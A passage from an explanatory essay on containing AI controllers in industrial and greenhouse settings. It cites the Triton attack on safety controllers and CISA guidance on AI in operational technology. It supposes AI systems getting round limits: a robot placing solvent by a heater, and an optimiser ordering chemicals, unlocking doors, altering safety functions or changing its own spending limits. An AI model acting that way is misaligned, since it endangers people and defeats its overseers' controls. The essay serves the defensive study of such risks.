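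Limits on a robot's movements are a weaker safeguard when the robot can handle many objects. It could stay within the limits while carrying a drum of solvent out of the storeroom, slowly and without touching anyone, and putting it down beside a heater. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to foresee that the robot might put solvent near a heater, or lock the storeroom.

A safety limit on one part of a system gives less protection when the software can reach other systems. A limit on the heating valve does not stop an optimiser from ordering chemicals, unlocking doors or changing another machine's set points. The software may also be able to reach the safety function itself. In 2017, intruders got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram its safety controllers with malware now known as Triton. A physical key on the controllers had been left in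 the position that permits programming. The attempt triggered a shutdown, which led to the discovery of the malware. No AI was involved, but any software with the same access would have had the same opportunity.

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software from "accidental or intentional corruption" and to make sure connecting another device doesn't create a hazard. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries gave more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They recommend sending data out of the plant to an AI system rather than giving that system standing access to the plant's network. They also recommend that people oversee the AI's decisions and that the plant be able to run safely without it, and they advise against letting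 language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses attacks, errors and models that become less accurate as conditions change. But restricting access would also limit what a controller with an unexpected ability could do.

The most dependable boiler cut-out for the greenhouse would be a temperature switch wired directly into the burner's power supply, with no software that the optimiser could reach. The purchasing account can't have a switch like that, so the grower would need either to set a spending limit that the optimiser has no permission to change or to keep the optimiser disconnected from the account.
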